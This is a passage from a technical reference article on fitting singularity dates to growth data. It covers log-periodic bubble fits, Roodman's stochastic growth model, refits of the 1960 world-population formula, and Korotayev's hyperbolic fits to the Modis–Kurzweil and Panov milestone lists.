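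Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, fitted the formula to the 834 days before the 1987 crash of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index and measured how sharply the misfit rises as the parameters move from their best values. In the fit to log prices, the misfit rose about two billion times more sharply in the steepest direction than in the flattest, which was almost entirely a change in the critical date. Some of that contrast comes from the units, because changing the date by one day is a much smaller step than changing an exponent by 1.

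Their simulations avoid this difficulty. They used 1,000 artificial price histories that followed the formula exactly, apart from noise that resembled the real misfits. In this noise, 94 percent of each day's misfit carried over to the next. By the rule above, 834 such days are worth about 26 independent observations (calculation made for this reference). From about 60 trading days before the crash, the average of the 1,000 estimated dates was close to the true date. But an investor has only one history, and the estimates from individual histories had a standard deviation of about half the time remaining. The 95 percent range therefore ran from the day of the forecast to about twice the time remaining, so with 60 trading days to go it covered the next 120.

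Brée and colleagues give the 80 percent range as one-third of the time remaining on either side of the true date. With a standard deviation of half the time remaining, that range would cover only about 50 percent, and an 80 percent range needs nearly two-thirds on either side. The corrected figure strengthens their conclusion that published 80 percent windows were too narrow. Analysts made those windows by varying the first and last day of the data and collecting the resulting dates. This shows that the data don't determine the date precisely, but the spread of those dates may not match the real uncertainty.

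A profile can reveal a plausible date that a single best fit misses, as it did for the 2015 bubble in Shanghai. Filimonov and colleagues fitted the 180 days up to 12 June, the day the index peaked. The least-squares date was 7 July, but the profile had a second low point 19 days earlier, on 18 June, with a sum of squares only about 1 percent larger and a relative likelihood of 0.64. An ordinary profile treats the refitted parameters as if they were known exactly, which can overstate how precisely the data determine the date. When Filimonov and colleagues corrected for this, 18 June became slightly more likely than 7 July.

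The length of the data window also mattered. Windows of up to 160 days correctly put the critical date at about the day of the analysis. Windows of 180 to 350 days put it 20 to 30 or 60 to 90 days later, and longer ones gave no stable answer. With windows longer than 550 days, the best-fitting date lay outside the 150-day search range, so the computer reported a meaningless interval at the edge of that range, much as in Pedersen's first attempt.

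Filimonov and colleagues also tested artificial prices with weak, independent noise. They could not identify the true date from 192 or 161 days before it, partly because their search looked only 150 days ahead. Estimates from different windows gradually converged as the date approached. With real prices, the estimates tended to remain different, which the team attributes to the formula being only an approximation. A long-range singularity date is like the earliest of these forecasts, but it is also based on only a few dozen observations instead of hundreds.

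Bubble fits can use oscillations in the data to help pin down the date, an advantage that fits of a plain hyperbola to population or output lack. Sornette and Johansen argue in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that a plain power law is very sensitive to noise, and that oscillations help because the fit can lock onto their rhythm. Brée and colleagues found the date slightly less precise without them. The oscillations help only if they are real. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) describes a test that accepts a fit only if it detects oscillations. In simulated data, the test accepted none of the pure power laws, 85 percent of the series whose oscillations were 2 percent as large as the power law, and all of those at 5 percent or more.

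### Roodman's random-growth model

Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) is the most careful attempt to put an error bar on a long-run singularity date. Roodman objects to the usual method of drawing a smooth curve and adding noise around it. Under that method, a plague or an early invention moves output off the curve for one observation and then has no further effect. But a society that invents the wheel a thousand years early grows from a higher level ever after.

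He therefore puts the randomness into growth itself. In the notation used here, his equation is

dy = (s·y^(1 + 1/k) + δy) dt + σ√(y · y^(1 + 1/k)) dW

Here y is world output. The term with s is the hyperbolic growth law, in which part of output is reinvested and larger economies grow faster. The term with δ represents steady depreciation. The last term adds a random shock at every instant, where dW is a random step that averages zero and σ sets the size of the shocks. Because each shock changes y, it also changes all later growth.

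Roodman chose the square root because it makes the equation solvable. The quantity x = y^(−1/k), which falls in a straight line when y grows hyperbolically, then follows a random process that financial economists use to model interest rates, and the formula for its probability distribution is known. Output becomes infinite when x reaches zero, so the singularity date is the time x first hits zero, and that time differs between possible histories.

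To estimate the four parameters, he uses the formula to compute how probable each observation was, given the previous one, and chooses the parameters that make the whole sequence most probable. This method works with uneven gaps between observations, which matters because his first two figures are 5,000 years apart and his last two only nine. The oldest observations get about a third of the weight of modern ones. On simulated histories, his estimates of 1/k had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for a regression like Kremer's. The simulations assumed that his equation was true, so they show how precise the method can be but don't test the equation.

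The preferred series in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Starting from the 2019 level, Roodman estimates a median singularity date of 2047, with a standard error of 8 years and a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063. The range of possible singularity dates is wider, because individual futures in the model vary around the median. In the model, the probability of never reaching a singularity is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make it avoidable.

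He also reports how the date changes with the data:

| Data | Exponent, k | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 1.8 | 2047 |
| Same, with ancient output lower | 2.0 | 2050 |
| Same, with ancient output higher | 1.6 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE | 1.6 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, with yearly data after 1950 | 1.9 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 1.7 | 2031 |
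| Same, with De Long's estimates of early incomes | 1.9 | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | about 2 | 2175 |

Raising or lowering all the ancient figures together, by a factor of up to 2.7, hardly moves the date. This test is limited because it shifts the early figures smoothly and leaves out errors that change direction from one century to the next. Using yearly instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 moves the date by 19 years, even though both describe the same seven decades. For population, the standard error is 48 years, and the late date reflects the fall in birth rates.

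### Where the model fails

If the equation were right, each new figure would be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the model's predicted distribution, regardless of where the previous figure fell. Roodman checked this by fitting the model only to the data before each observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. The model therefore underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and has overestimated it recently.

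So the misfits persist from one observation to the next, even in a model that carries shocks forward. This undermines the standard error of 8 years, which assumes no such pattern. Roodman also says his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure, which is probably the larger omission.

Ignoring the randomness, an exponent of 1.8 and 28 years remaining before the singularity imply growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019, but output had grown about 3.6 percent a year since 2000, doubling over that period. A hyperbola with the same exponent and the actual growth rate would reach its singularity in about 2069, outside the 95 percent range (calculations made for this reference). The model misses because it predicts growth from the level of output alone and gives no special weight to recent growth. In the model's defense, recent decades may be an unusually slow spell, as others have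 been. But anyone who wants a date for *this* century should probably give the current growth rate more weight than the model does.

An economic objection is that the feedback has changed, because more output no longer leads to more people and hence to more ideas. Income per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of about 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Roodman replies that theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. In standard growth models, growth is steady because the economist assumes that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. Population growth is the best candidate for that fixed rate, but in the United States it fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. This is a good reason not to take steady growth for granted. But the link between output and population is still broken, and a fit to the centuries when that link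 held cannot show when something else might replace it.

Others object that new ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman answers that output can still accelerate if the resources for research grow fast enough, and his estimate implies roughly constant returns to research over the very long run. A simpler objection is that physical limits prevent infinite output. Roodman accepts this, and when he adds natural resources to a simulated economy, growth uses them up and the explosion turns into a collapse. An accelerating model therefore need not end in infinity, but then t* marks only roughly when the pattern breaks. Roodman also reads t* this way, as a sign that the economy is unstable, and he considers artificial intelligence the most plausible route to another acceleration.

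### What to report beside a date

The right-hand column fills in the minimum for the eight-point population fit (all calculated for this reference).

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Series, span and number of observations | World population (MAA), 1000–1960, eight |
| Best date and exponent, and whether the exponent was free | 2032, k = 1.01, free |
| Interval, with its cutoff | 2021–2044, R above 0.05 |
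| Range of dates searched, and whether the best date was at its edge | 2010–2070, no |
| Misfit of the best fit and of its limit as the date goes to infinity | 1.6% and 29% (exponential) |
| Correlation between successive misfits | About zero, but eight points are too few to tell |
| Date with the exponent fixed at nearby values | About 2010 for k = 0.9, about 2052 for k = 1.1 |
| Largest change from one reasonable substitution in the data | 25 years earlier, with 265 million in the year 1000 |

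## Testing a fitted date on later data

The error bar on a fitted date comes from the same data as the fit, so later data provide a harder test. An analyst can fit the curve to the figures up to some past year, record the singularity date and the forecast for the next observation, then add that observation, refit and repeat. If the series follows a single hyperbola, the date should stay within its error bar and the forecasts should miss by no more than the usual scatter.

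If refitting on later data moves the date earlier, growth is accelerating more sharply than the fitted curve. If the fit uses k = 1 and only the latest few years, and the date moves later by more than one year per year, the growth rate is falling.

### Refitting world population

The table below applies the test to the MAA population figures from 1000 to 1985. It adds 7 billion for 2011, from a booklet by Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), and the World Bank's 8.062 billion for 2023, which Yakovenko uses. The last forecast is for October 2026, when TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the population at about 8.3 billion. All the fits use logarithms with k = 1. The final column repeats the fits with the atlas's 265 million for the year 1000 instead of the MAA's 200 million (calculations made for this reference).

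| Last year in the fit | Date, t* | Forecast of next figure (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Date with 265 million in 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 2027 | 1.62 in 1900 | 1.61 | 2136 |
| 1900 | 2028 | 1.75 in 1910 | 1.75 | 2069 |
| 1960 | 2030 | 3.44 in 1970 | 3.71 | 2045 |
| 1985 | 2027 | 12.5 in 2011 | 7.0 | 2034 |
| 2011 | 2039 | 14.0 in 2023 | 8.1 | 2042 |
| 2023 | 2048 | 11.5 in October 2026 | 8.3 | 2050 |

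With the MAA figures, the fitted date stays within three years as the end of the data moves from 1800 to 1985. The next forecast was almost 80 percent too high, even though the test would have looked reassuring in 1985. The 1985 fit gives an earlier date than the 1960 fit because the totals for 1970 and 1985 were both above the 1960 curve. Later fits no longer describe the data well; the 2023 fit gives 9.7 billion for its own last observation.

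The last column shows that the fitted date's stability depended on one guess about the year 1000. With the atlas's figure for that year, the date moves a century earlier between the first fit and the fourth.

A date fitted to two recent figures responds to new data much faster than one fitted to the whole series. The MAA pair 1980–1985 gave 2041. The pair 1987–2011, starting from 5 billion, gives 2071, and 2011–2023 gives 2102 (calculations made for this reference). The date moves nearly two years later for each year that passes, so the growth rate is falling.

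### The record of the 1960 formula

The formula of von Foerster and colleagues has the longest run of later data to test it against. The table compares it with the world population milestones in Quaker Earthcare Witness (3 billion in 1960, 4 billion in 1974, 5 billion in 1987 and 7 billion in 2011). The recorded figures for 1975, 2000 and 2020 are interpolations between those milestones and the World Bank's figure for 2023 (calculations made for this reference).

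| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Recorded compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 14% above |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 12% below |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 40% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 71% below |

Two follow-ups appeared in *Science* while the population was still above the curve, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Umpleby lists both in *Papers on World Population*. The table shows that the population was well ahead of the curve, which supports Umpleby's title and answers Serrin's question.

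Growth ahead of the formula's schedule is still an error in the formula, even if it sounds like a success. By 1975 the formula was too low by 14 percent, twice its typical misfit in 1960.

The size of the lead depends on which population estimates one uses. *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (Keyfitz, 1977), written in September 1976, described the world as "now passing the 4 billion mark", about two years after the date now estimated. Using that timing reduces the lead from 14 percent to 8 percent (calculation made for this reference). A strict test would use only the estimates available at each date, but few analysts do this.

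### Why the totals hid the slowdown

Shendruk dates the peak in population growth to the 1960s, yet the total did not fall below the formula until about 1993. Growth rates between the milestones explain the delay (calculations made for this reference):

| Period | Yearly growth in the formula | Recorded yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1974–1987 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987–2011 | 3.8% | 1.4% |

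In the 1960s and early 1970s the population grew faster than the formula predicted and rose above the predicted values. From the mid-1970s it grew more slowly than predicted, and the gap closed over almost two decades. In 1987 the population was still above the predicted value, but the gap had halved since 1974 and the growth rate was already well below the formula's.

A total is the sum of all past growth, so it responds late to a change in the growth rate. The singularity date depends on the growth rate at the end of the data, through t* = t + k/g, and a curve can match the total while having the wrong growth rate. In 1993 the formula gave almost exactly the right population, because a newer error had just cancelled an older one in the opposite direction, but its growth rate of about 3 percent was roughly twice the real one.

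This also explains why people disagree about when the formula failed. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) says the formula was on track through 1973, about when population growth fell behind the formula's. MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead of schedule in 1994. Both dates are close to when the actual population fell below the formula's total. On the graph in *End of the world in 2026?*, the gap becomes obvious around 2000. For a singularity date, the slowdown in growth is the most useful of these criteria because it gives the earliest warning.

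Willms refitted the model in 2010 with the data since 1960 and concluded that the data no longer supported it. He proposed S-shaped curves with five free parameters, which yield a maximum population. This maximum is very uncertain, like the ceilings of the sigmoids fitted to AI time horizons, because the population had not levelled off.

### Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon

Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They put their own accuracy at about 10 years. They called the calculations simple and did not show them.

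With k = 1, the time remaining is one divided by the growth rate, so the claims translate directly into growth rates (calculations made for this reference, with t* = 2027):

| Ruler and year | Claimed error | Share of time remaining | Growth rate the ruler would need to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne, 800 | 300 years | 24% | 0.07–0.11% a year |
| Elizabeth I, 1600 | 110 years | 26% | 0.19–0.32% a year |
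| Napoleon, 1800 | 30 years | 13% | 0.39–0.51% a year |

For the claim about Charlemagne to hold, the population must have grown by between 52 and 86 percent from the year 1 to 800. The atlas shows growth of 56 percent, but only by the year 1000, and the United Nations series shows just 3 percent by then. Fits to those two series up to 1000, reported in an earlier section, miss 2027 by about 760 and 29,000 years respectively.

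Elizabeth's case depends on the same uncertain figure as the refits, the population in 1000. It also uses the population in 1650, although she died in 1603. If the 1650 population was 545 million, a date within 110 years of 2027 requires a population between 159 and 233 million in 1000. The MAA's 200 million qualifies, but every figure in *Historical Estimates of World Population* is higher. Napoleon's case is the strongest. With the same 545 million for 1650, a date within 30 years of 2027 requires a population between 863 and 960 million in 1800, and the MAA's 906 million gives 2027 almost exactly. The full range of published estimates for 1800 gives dates from 1941 to 2105.

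All of these are modern reconstructions, so the first two rulers could not have had the evidence, and it is doubtful that Napoleon could have.

They would also have needed to know the exponent. For a given growth rate, an exponent that is 24 percent too high puts the singularity 24 percent further away, which is the whole margin of error in Charlemagne's case. Growth in his time was too slow for any data to distinguish k = 1 from k = 2, or from an exponential. They would have needed the equation with k already set to 1, and that value came from a fit to data from the following eleven centuries.

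Even if the claim were true, it would show only that earlier fits agree with the 1960 fit, because the three rulers' errors are measured from 2027, which was itself a fitted date.

### 13 November 2026

A month before the fitted date of 2026.87, the formula gives about 2 trillion people, roughly 250 times the recorded 8.3 billion (calculation made for this reference). After that date, the time remaining is negative, and a negative number raised to the power 0.99 is not a real number, so the formula no longer gives a population. If the exponent k is exactly 1, the formula gives a negative population, as Yakovenko points out.

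With the other parameters unchanged, no choice of date makes the formula match both the size of the population and its growth rate. Even a singularity in 2032, the latest date within the published error of ±5.50 years, would require about 33 billion people in November 2026. Moving the date to 2049 gives 8.3 billion, but with growth of about 4.4 percent a year, compared with an actual rate of about 0.9 percent since 2023 (calculations made for this reference).

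In Gibbs, Joel Cohen explains the failure by saying that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." That is true of the equation but not quite of the article, which ends with a call to halve the birth rate. Rocha thinks von Foerster's larger argument was that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt and regulate themselves. The article's closing pages give this some support, but the reading is convenient in hindsight, because it would make von Foerster right whether the population stayed on the curve or left it.

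### Reading the date as a turning point

Nobody expects the population to become infinite, so several authors treat t* as the date when something changes. This interpretation is useful only if some observation could count against it.

Johansen and Sornette date the singularity to 2052, plus or minus ten years, and take it as a sign that the old pattern of growth must give way to a new one. They knew that the growth rate had peaked around 1970, some 80 years before that date. They describe this as a rounding-off of the singularity and conclude that the transition has already begun. They still consider it abrupt, because 80 years is only about 4 percent of the two thousand years of acceleration.

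By that measure almost any change would be abrupt. World population has more than doubled since 1970, so those years account for a large part of all population growth. It would count against the reading if growth began to accelerate again along the old curve, or if the growth rate kept drifting down through the 2040s and 2050s with nothing to set those decades apart from earlier ones. The date 2052 carries very little information if the transition is wide enough to start 80 years early, as a defender might argue.

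**An inflection.** Korotayev reads the singularity as an inflection point: the pace of change rises until about t* and slows afterwards. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had given this idea an exact form for population, which Yakovenko describes. Kapitza changed the speed of growth from C/(t* − t)² to

dN/dt = C/((t* − t)² + τ²)

where τ is a fixed number of years. Far from t*, the extra term hardly matters and the population grows hyperbolically. At t*, the yearly increase reaches its maximum of C/τ². After that, it shrinks in a mirror image of its rise, and the population levels off at twice the size it had at t*.

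This version makes two testable predictions, and the first has failed. In 1996 Kapitza expected the largest yearly increase in population around 2007. He later changed this to 2000, but the increase had already peaked by then. Yakovenko adds that neither year matches 2030, when the reciprocal line reaches zero, although Kapitza's equation requires the two dates to be the same. The second prediction is a final population of about 12 billion, given an inflection in 2000 at about 6.1 billion (calculation made for this reference). A lasting decline before the population reaches that level would refute it.

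Korotayev applies the idea to the pace of social and technological change in general, so the population figures do not settle whether he is right. Major changes arriving at ever shorter intervals long after t* would count against him. This test is slow because it can take decades to agree on which changes were major.

**A peak.** Yakovenko makes the most exact prediction and therefore the easiest one to test. He rounds off the population itself, using the square root described earlier:

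N = C/√((t* − t)² + τ²)

With t* = 2030 and τ = 32 years, this has a maximum of C/τ, or about 8.23 billion people, in 2030. The curve is symmetrical, so the population in 2062 is the same as in 1998, about 5.8 billion. (His full formula also includes his fit to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which makes little difference near the peak.)

He supports this with an argument about time scales. Differentiating the logarithm of N gives the growth rate:

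g = (t* − t)/((t* − t)² + τ²)

The relative growth rate peaks at 1/(2τ), or one part in 64 per year, when the time remaining equals τ. Yakovenko notes that 64 years is about a human lifetime and suggests that a population cannot change much faster than its members live and die. This is a sensible reason to expect a hyperbola to stop fitting several decades before its singularity date, as it did.

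Like the 1960 formula, his curve follows the totals but does not fit the growth rates. It puts the fastest growth in the late 1990s, at about 1.6 percent a year. The recorded rate averaged 2.1 percent between 1960 and 1974 and had fallen to about 1.4 percent by the 1990s.

The end of the curve is even harder to believe, because the population would be shrinking by about 1.6 percent a year in 2062. The world's yearly death rate is now a little under 0.8 percent, so even with no births, it would have to double.

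The first results are unfavorable. Yakovenko's full formula gives 8.19 billion people in October 2026, growing by about 0.3 percent a year (calculations made for this reference). The recorded population is 8.3 billion, which is above even the formula's predicted maximum of 8.23 billion. Part of the gap may be due to rounding and to Yakovenko's use of World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's. The growth rate is a more serious problem, because it would have to fall from about 0.9 percent to zero in under four years. A World Bank total clearly above 8.23 billion, or a population still growing in the early 2030s, would refute the formula.

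The UN's 2024 projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s, more than half a century later. It is based on births and deaths at each age, so it accounts for the large number of young people who have not yet had children. But the UN lowered its forecasts between 2017 and 2022, and Yakovenko expects further cuts, so this projection is not a reliable standard either. A peak before 2050 would be strong evidence against the UN's central projection.

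Yakovenko says that a delay of a decade or two would not alter his main findings. That may be true of the general expectation of an early peak, which matches the UN's low scenarios better than its central one. But a peak in 2045 would rule out this curve as the explanation, given his own argument for 2030 over later dates.

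## Milestone lists and the dates 2027 and 2029

Unlike a census, a milestone list gives only dates, so someone has to choose the events and turn the gaps between them into a rate that can be fitted. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did this for two lists that run from the distant past to the 1990s. The fitted singularity dates are 2029 and 2027, almost the same as the date from the 1960 population fit.

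### The two lists

The physicist and futurist Theodore Modis compiled the first list in 2002. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous by plotting it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), so Korotayev calls it the Modis–Kurzweil list. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, presented the other list in 2003. The table places roughly corresponding entries side by side. Modis's dates are in years before 2000. Where Panov gives a range, the table uses the midpoint, as Korotayev does in his calculations.

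| Modis–Kurzweil | Panov |
|---|---|
| 10 billion: Milky Way | |
| 4 billion: life on Earth | 4 billion years ago: life on Earth |
| 2 billion: cells with nuclei | 1.5 billion: oxygen crisis |
| 1 billion: multicellular life | |
| 430 million: Cambrian explosion, land plants | 550 million: Cambrian explosion |
| 210 million: first mammals and dinosaurs | 235 million: rise of the reptiles |
| 139 million: flowering plants | |
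| 54.6 million: first primates | 66 million: rise of the mammals |
| 28.5 million: first hominids | 22.5 million: spread of the apes |
| 16.5 million: first orangutan | |
| 5.1 million: humans and chimpanzees diverge | 4.4 million: human line separates from apes |
| 2.2 million: stone tools | 1.8 million: stone tools |
| 555,000: *Homo sapiens* | 650,000: fire |
| 325,000: fire | 400,000: standardized stone tools |
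| 200,000: human DNA types diverge | |
| 105,700: modern humans, burial | 125,000: Neanderthal culture, burial |
| 35,800: rock art | 40,000: advanced hunting tools, art |
| 19,200: techniques for starting fire | |
| 11,000: agriculture | 10,500: agriculture |
| 4,907: wheel, writing | 3500 BCE: states, writing |
| 2,437: Greek city states, Buddha | 650 BCE: empires, new philosophies |
| 1,440: decimals, fall of Rome | 515 CE: start of the Middle Ages |
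| 539: printing, New World | 1500: printing, manufacture |
| 225: Industrial Revolution | 1835: steam, telegraph |
| 100: modern physics, cars, electricity | |
| 50: DNA structure, nuclear energy | 1950: information revolution |
| 5: internet, human genome | 1991: collapse of the Communist bloc |

Korotayev compared the two bibliographies and found no shared sources. The lists also differ a good deal. Modis has 27 milestones and Panov has 20. Panov dates the Cambrian explosion 120 million years earlier than Modis does, and fire twice as far back. Korotayev writes that he had "lots of complaints" about the choice of events and their dates, and that he took the lists seriously only after seeing how well a hyperbola fitted them.

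### From gaps to rates

Kurzweil's chart shows the time from each event to the next. Panov inverted each gap to get a rate in milestones per year, and Korotayev did the same for both lists. In Modis's list, the 45-year gap between 1950 and 1995 gives a rate of 1/45, or 0.022 milestones per year. Korotayev assigned each rate to the year in which its gap begins, so the 1995 milestone, the last on the list, has no rate.

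He then ran a power-law regression of the rate on the time remaining, choosing the singularity date by least squares:

| | Modis–Kurzweil | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gaps | 26 | 19 |
| Singularity date, t* | 2029 | 2027 |
| Exponent, k | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Scale constant, C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

Repeating the regressions for this reference on the published dates gives about 2031 for the first list and 2028 for the second, with nearly the same k and R². For the first list, R² differs by less than one part in a million between 2029 and 2031, so the small disagreement with Korotayev is unimportant.

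Kurzweil described the acceleration as exponential. Korotayev reports in his slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, that an exponential curve fitted to the same rates has an R² of only 0.28. Korotayev is right that these rates are far from exponential. But an exponential was never a serious alternative to the hyperbola for a list that covers ten billion years, because it cannot describe both a gap of six billion years and one of 45 years. It would be more useful to ask which lists would not have given a hyperbola.

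### Why the exponent is close to 1

Suppose that each milestone is a constant fraction q as far from t* as the one before it. If q is one half, the times remaining might be 800 years, then 400, 200 and 100. The gap after a milestone is the time remaining at that milestone minus the time remaining at the next one:

gap = (t* − t) − q(t* − t) = (1 − q)(t* − t)

The rate is one over the gap:

rate = 1/((1 − q)(t* − t))

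This is a hyperbola with k = 1 and C = 1/(1 − q). A k close to 1 therefore means only that the typical ratio between successive times remaining is about the same early and late in the list. Milestones with a constant ratio are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of time remaining.

The ratio need not be steady. If 20 events fall at random along that logarithmic scale, with the same chance of an event at every point, some gaps will be much longer than a steady ratio would give and others much shorter. The expected exponent is still 1, because the odds are the same in every era. With as many events as Panov has, over the same span, R² would be about 0.97 (calculation made for this reference).

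C depends on how many events the compiler puts on the list. If t* is 2029, the time remaining in Modis's list falls from 10 billion years to 34 years over 26 steps. The average ratio per step is the 26th root of 34 divided by 10 billion, or 0.47, so C should be about 1.9, compared with the fitted value of 2.05. In Panov's list, the time remaining falls from 4 billion years to 36 years over 19 steps, which gives a ratio of 0.38 and a C of 1.6. If Modis had used 100 milestones for the same 10 billion years, the ratio would be 0.82 and C would be 5.6 (calculations made for this reference). So spreading 20 to 27 events across billions of years gives a C near 2, with each milestone about half as far from the singularity as the last.

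The technology list of Grinin and colleagues confirms this. Korotayev notes in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a later version of his analysis, that their list has almost twice as many transitions since the start of farming as Panov's. The time remaining shrinks at each step by a factor of about 2.7 in Panov's list and about 1.6 in the longer one, which is roughly the square root of 2.7.

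C also depends on where in the gap the rate is placed, a choice that has nothing to do with history. Korotayev places it at the start. He reports in a footnote that Alexey Fomin placed it in the middle and got a C closer to 1 than to 2 for Panov's list. With a constant ratio q, placing the rate in the middle gives C = (1 + q)/(2(1 − q)), which is 1.1 when q is 0.38.

Korotayev simplifies both equations by setting k to 1 while keeping the old C. For Panov's list, this changes k by only 0.01 but makes the earliest rate about 25 percent higher, because four billion raised to the power 0.01 is about 1.25. Refitting with k = 1 lowers C from about 1.9 to 1.67 (calculations made for this reference).

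### What an R² of 0.999 allows

The Modis–Kurzweil rates span eight orders of magnitude, from one milestone in 6 billion years to one in 45 years. Their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 5.7, which corresponds to a factor of about 300. R² measures the misfits relative to that spread. The fit leaves 0.0011 of the squared variation unexplained, so the typical misfit is √0.0011 × 5.7 ≈ 0.19 in the logarithm, or roughly 20 percent (calculation made for this reference).

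Some of the misfits are larger. Korotayev's equation gives 108 million years between the first mammals and the first flowering plants, but the list gives 71 million. Between stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, the equation gives 1.1 million years and the list gives 1.6 million. Neither point is visibly off the line on a graph whose vertical axis runs from one ten-billionth to one.

A 20 percent misfit is still small. Randomly scattered events would typically miss by a factor of more than two, so both lists are much more regular than chance would make them. This regularity may reflect something real about evolution and history, but it would also appear if Modis and Panov each tried to give every era its fair share of events, which is natural when writing such a list.

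The last rate in Modis's list is for 1950, 79 years before 2029, so a 20 percent error in the time remaining would move the date by about 16 years.

### Which milestones determine the date

Moving t* by ten years changes the time remaining from 1950 by 13 percent, but changes the time remaining from the origin of the Milky Way by only one part in a billion. Only the recent gaps can therefore help determine the date.

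If k and C are held fixed, the information that each gap carries about t* is proportional to one over the square of its time remaining. For the Modis–Kurzweil list, with t* at 2029, the shares are as follows (calculated for this reference):

| Gap | Share of the information on t* |
|---|---|
| 1950 to 1995 | 67% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 25% |
| 1775 to 1900 | 6% |
| All 23 earlier gaps | 2% |

The two gaps since 1900 carry more than 90 percent of the weight. The 19 gaps before the wheel and writing, which cover all but the last five thousand years, carry about 0.005 percent in total. They help to determine k and C, but they could all be wrong by tens of percent with almost no direct effect on whether the fitted singularity falls in 2029 or 2079. In Panov's list, the last two gaps carry 98 percent of the weight.

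With misfits of 20 percent and so few useful gaps, the date has a standard error of 13 years even if k and C are known exactly. If the fit also estimates k and C, the standard error rises to about 17 years for either list (calculations made for this reference). Korotayev states no error for 2029 or 2027. In an interview with HSE University, he gave 2106 as the date of a further singularity, "give or take 20-30 years", which seems a more realistic margin for 2027 and 2029 too.

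The profile of the fit to the Modis–Kurzweil list gives a fuller picture (calculated for this reference):

| Date fixed at | Exponent, k | R² | Typical misfit | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.994 | 0.9986 | 21.1% | 0.07 |
| 2010 | 0.998 | 0.9988 | 19.9% | 0.33 |
| 2031 (best) | 1.004 | 0.9989 | 19.1% | 1 |
| 2050 | 1.009 | 0.9988 | 19.5% | 0.56 |
| 2080 | 1.015 | 0.9986 | 21.2% | 0.06 |

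Keeping every date with a relative likelihood above 0.05, as in the earlier population example, gives an interval from 1998 to 2083. Fits with the singularity set at 2000 or 2080 both give an exponent within 2 percent of 1 and an R² that rounds to 0.999. Because the list is so long, changing t* by 80 years changes k by only 0.02, so the trade-off between the exponent and the date that causes trouble in population fits is hard to see here.

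Even this interval is calculated as if the misfits were independent, but they are not, because neighboring gaps share a milestone. Dating one event too late makes the gap before it too long and the gap after it too short.

### Moving, dropping and adding a milestone

Because the date depends so heavily on the last few entries, it is worth changing them one at a time. Each row below repeats the full regression on Modis's list, with k, C and t* all free (calculated for this reference):

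| Change to the list | Date, t* |
|---|---|
| None | 2031 |
| Last milestone moved from 1995 to 1985 | 2017 |
| Last milestone moved from 1995 to 2003 | 2041 |
| Last milestone dropped, so the list ends in 1950 | 2005 |
| Last two dropped, so the list ends in 1900 | 2043 |
| A new milestone added in 2005 | 2016 |
| A new milestone added in 2022 | 2046 |
| A new milestone added in 2033 | 2061 |

The exponent stays between 1.00 and 1.01 in the first seven rows and is about 1.01 in the eighth, and R² is at least 0.998 throughout. A reader could not tell from the usual summary of the fit that the date had moved by decades.

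Each of these changes is plausible. The last entry combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome and dates both to 1995, but scientists finished sequencing the genome in 2003. Using 2003 moves the predicted singularity ten years later. It would be equally reasonable to use the 1980s, when the internet's basic protocols came into use, which would put the predicted singularity in the past.

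The rows with new milestones also show why later history is a poor test of such a fit. By Korotayev's simplified equation, the milestones after 1995 should have come around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026 (calculation made for this reference). People could disagree about whether smartphones, gene editing and several advances in artificial intelligence count as those milestones. Population figures leave much less room for such choices.

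Modis rejects these dates. In an update to his work, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he argues that an accelerating trend (he calls it exponential) would have brought milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he sees none. He prefers a logistic curve for the growth of complexity, which puts the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. If he is right about 2033, refitting a hyperbola to his own list gives 2061, as in the last row, though he does not think anyone should refit one. Modis (2012) had already argued that the expected events were overdue and that the rate of change might soon slow down. *Fresh Look at the Global History* (Harper, 2020), a review of a book on the subject, reports that Modis considers forecasting a singularity "pure speculation".

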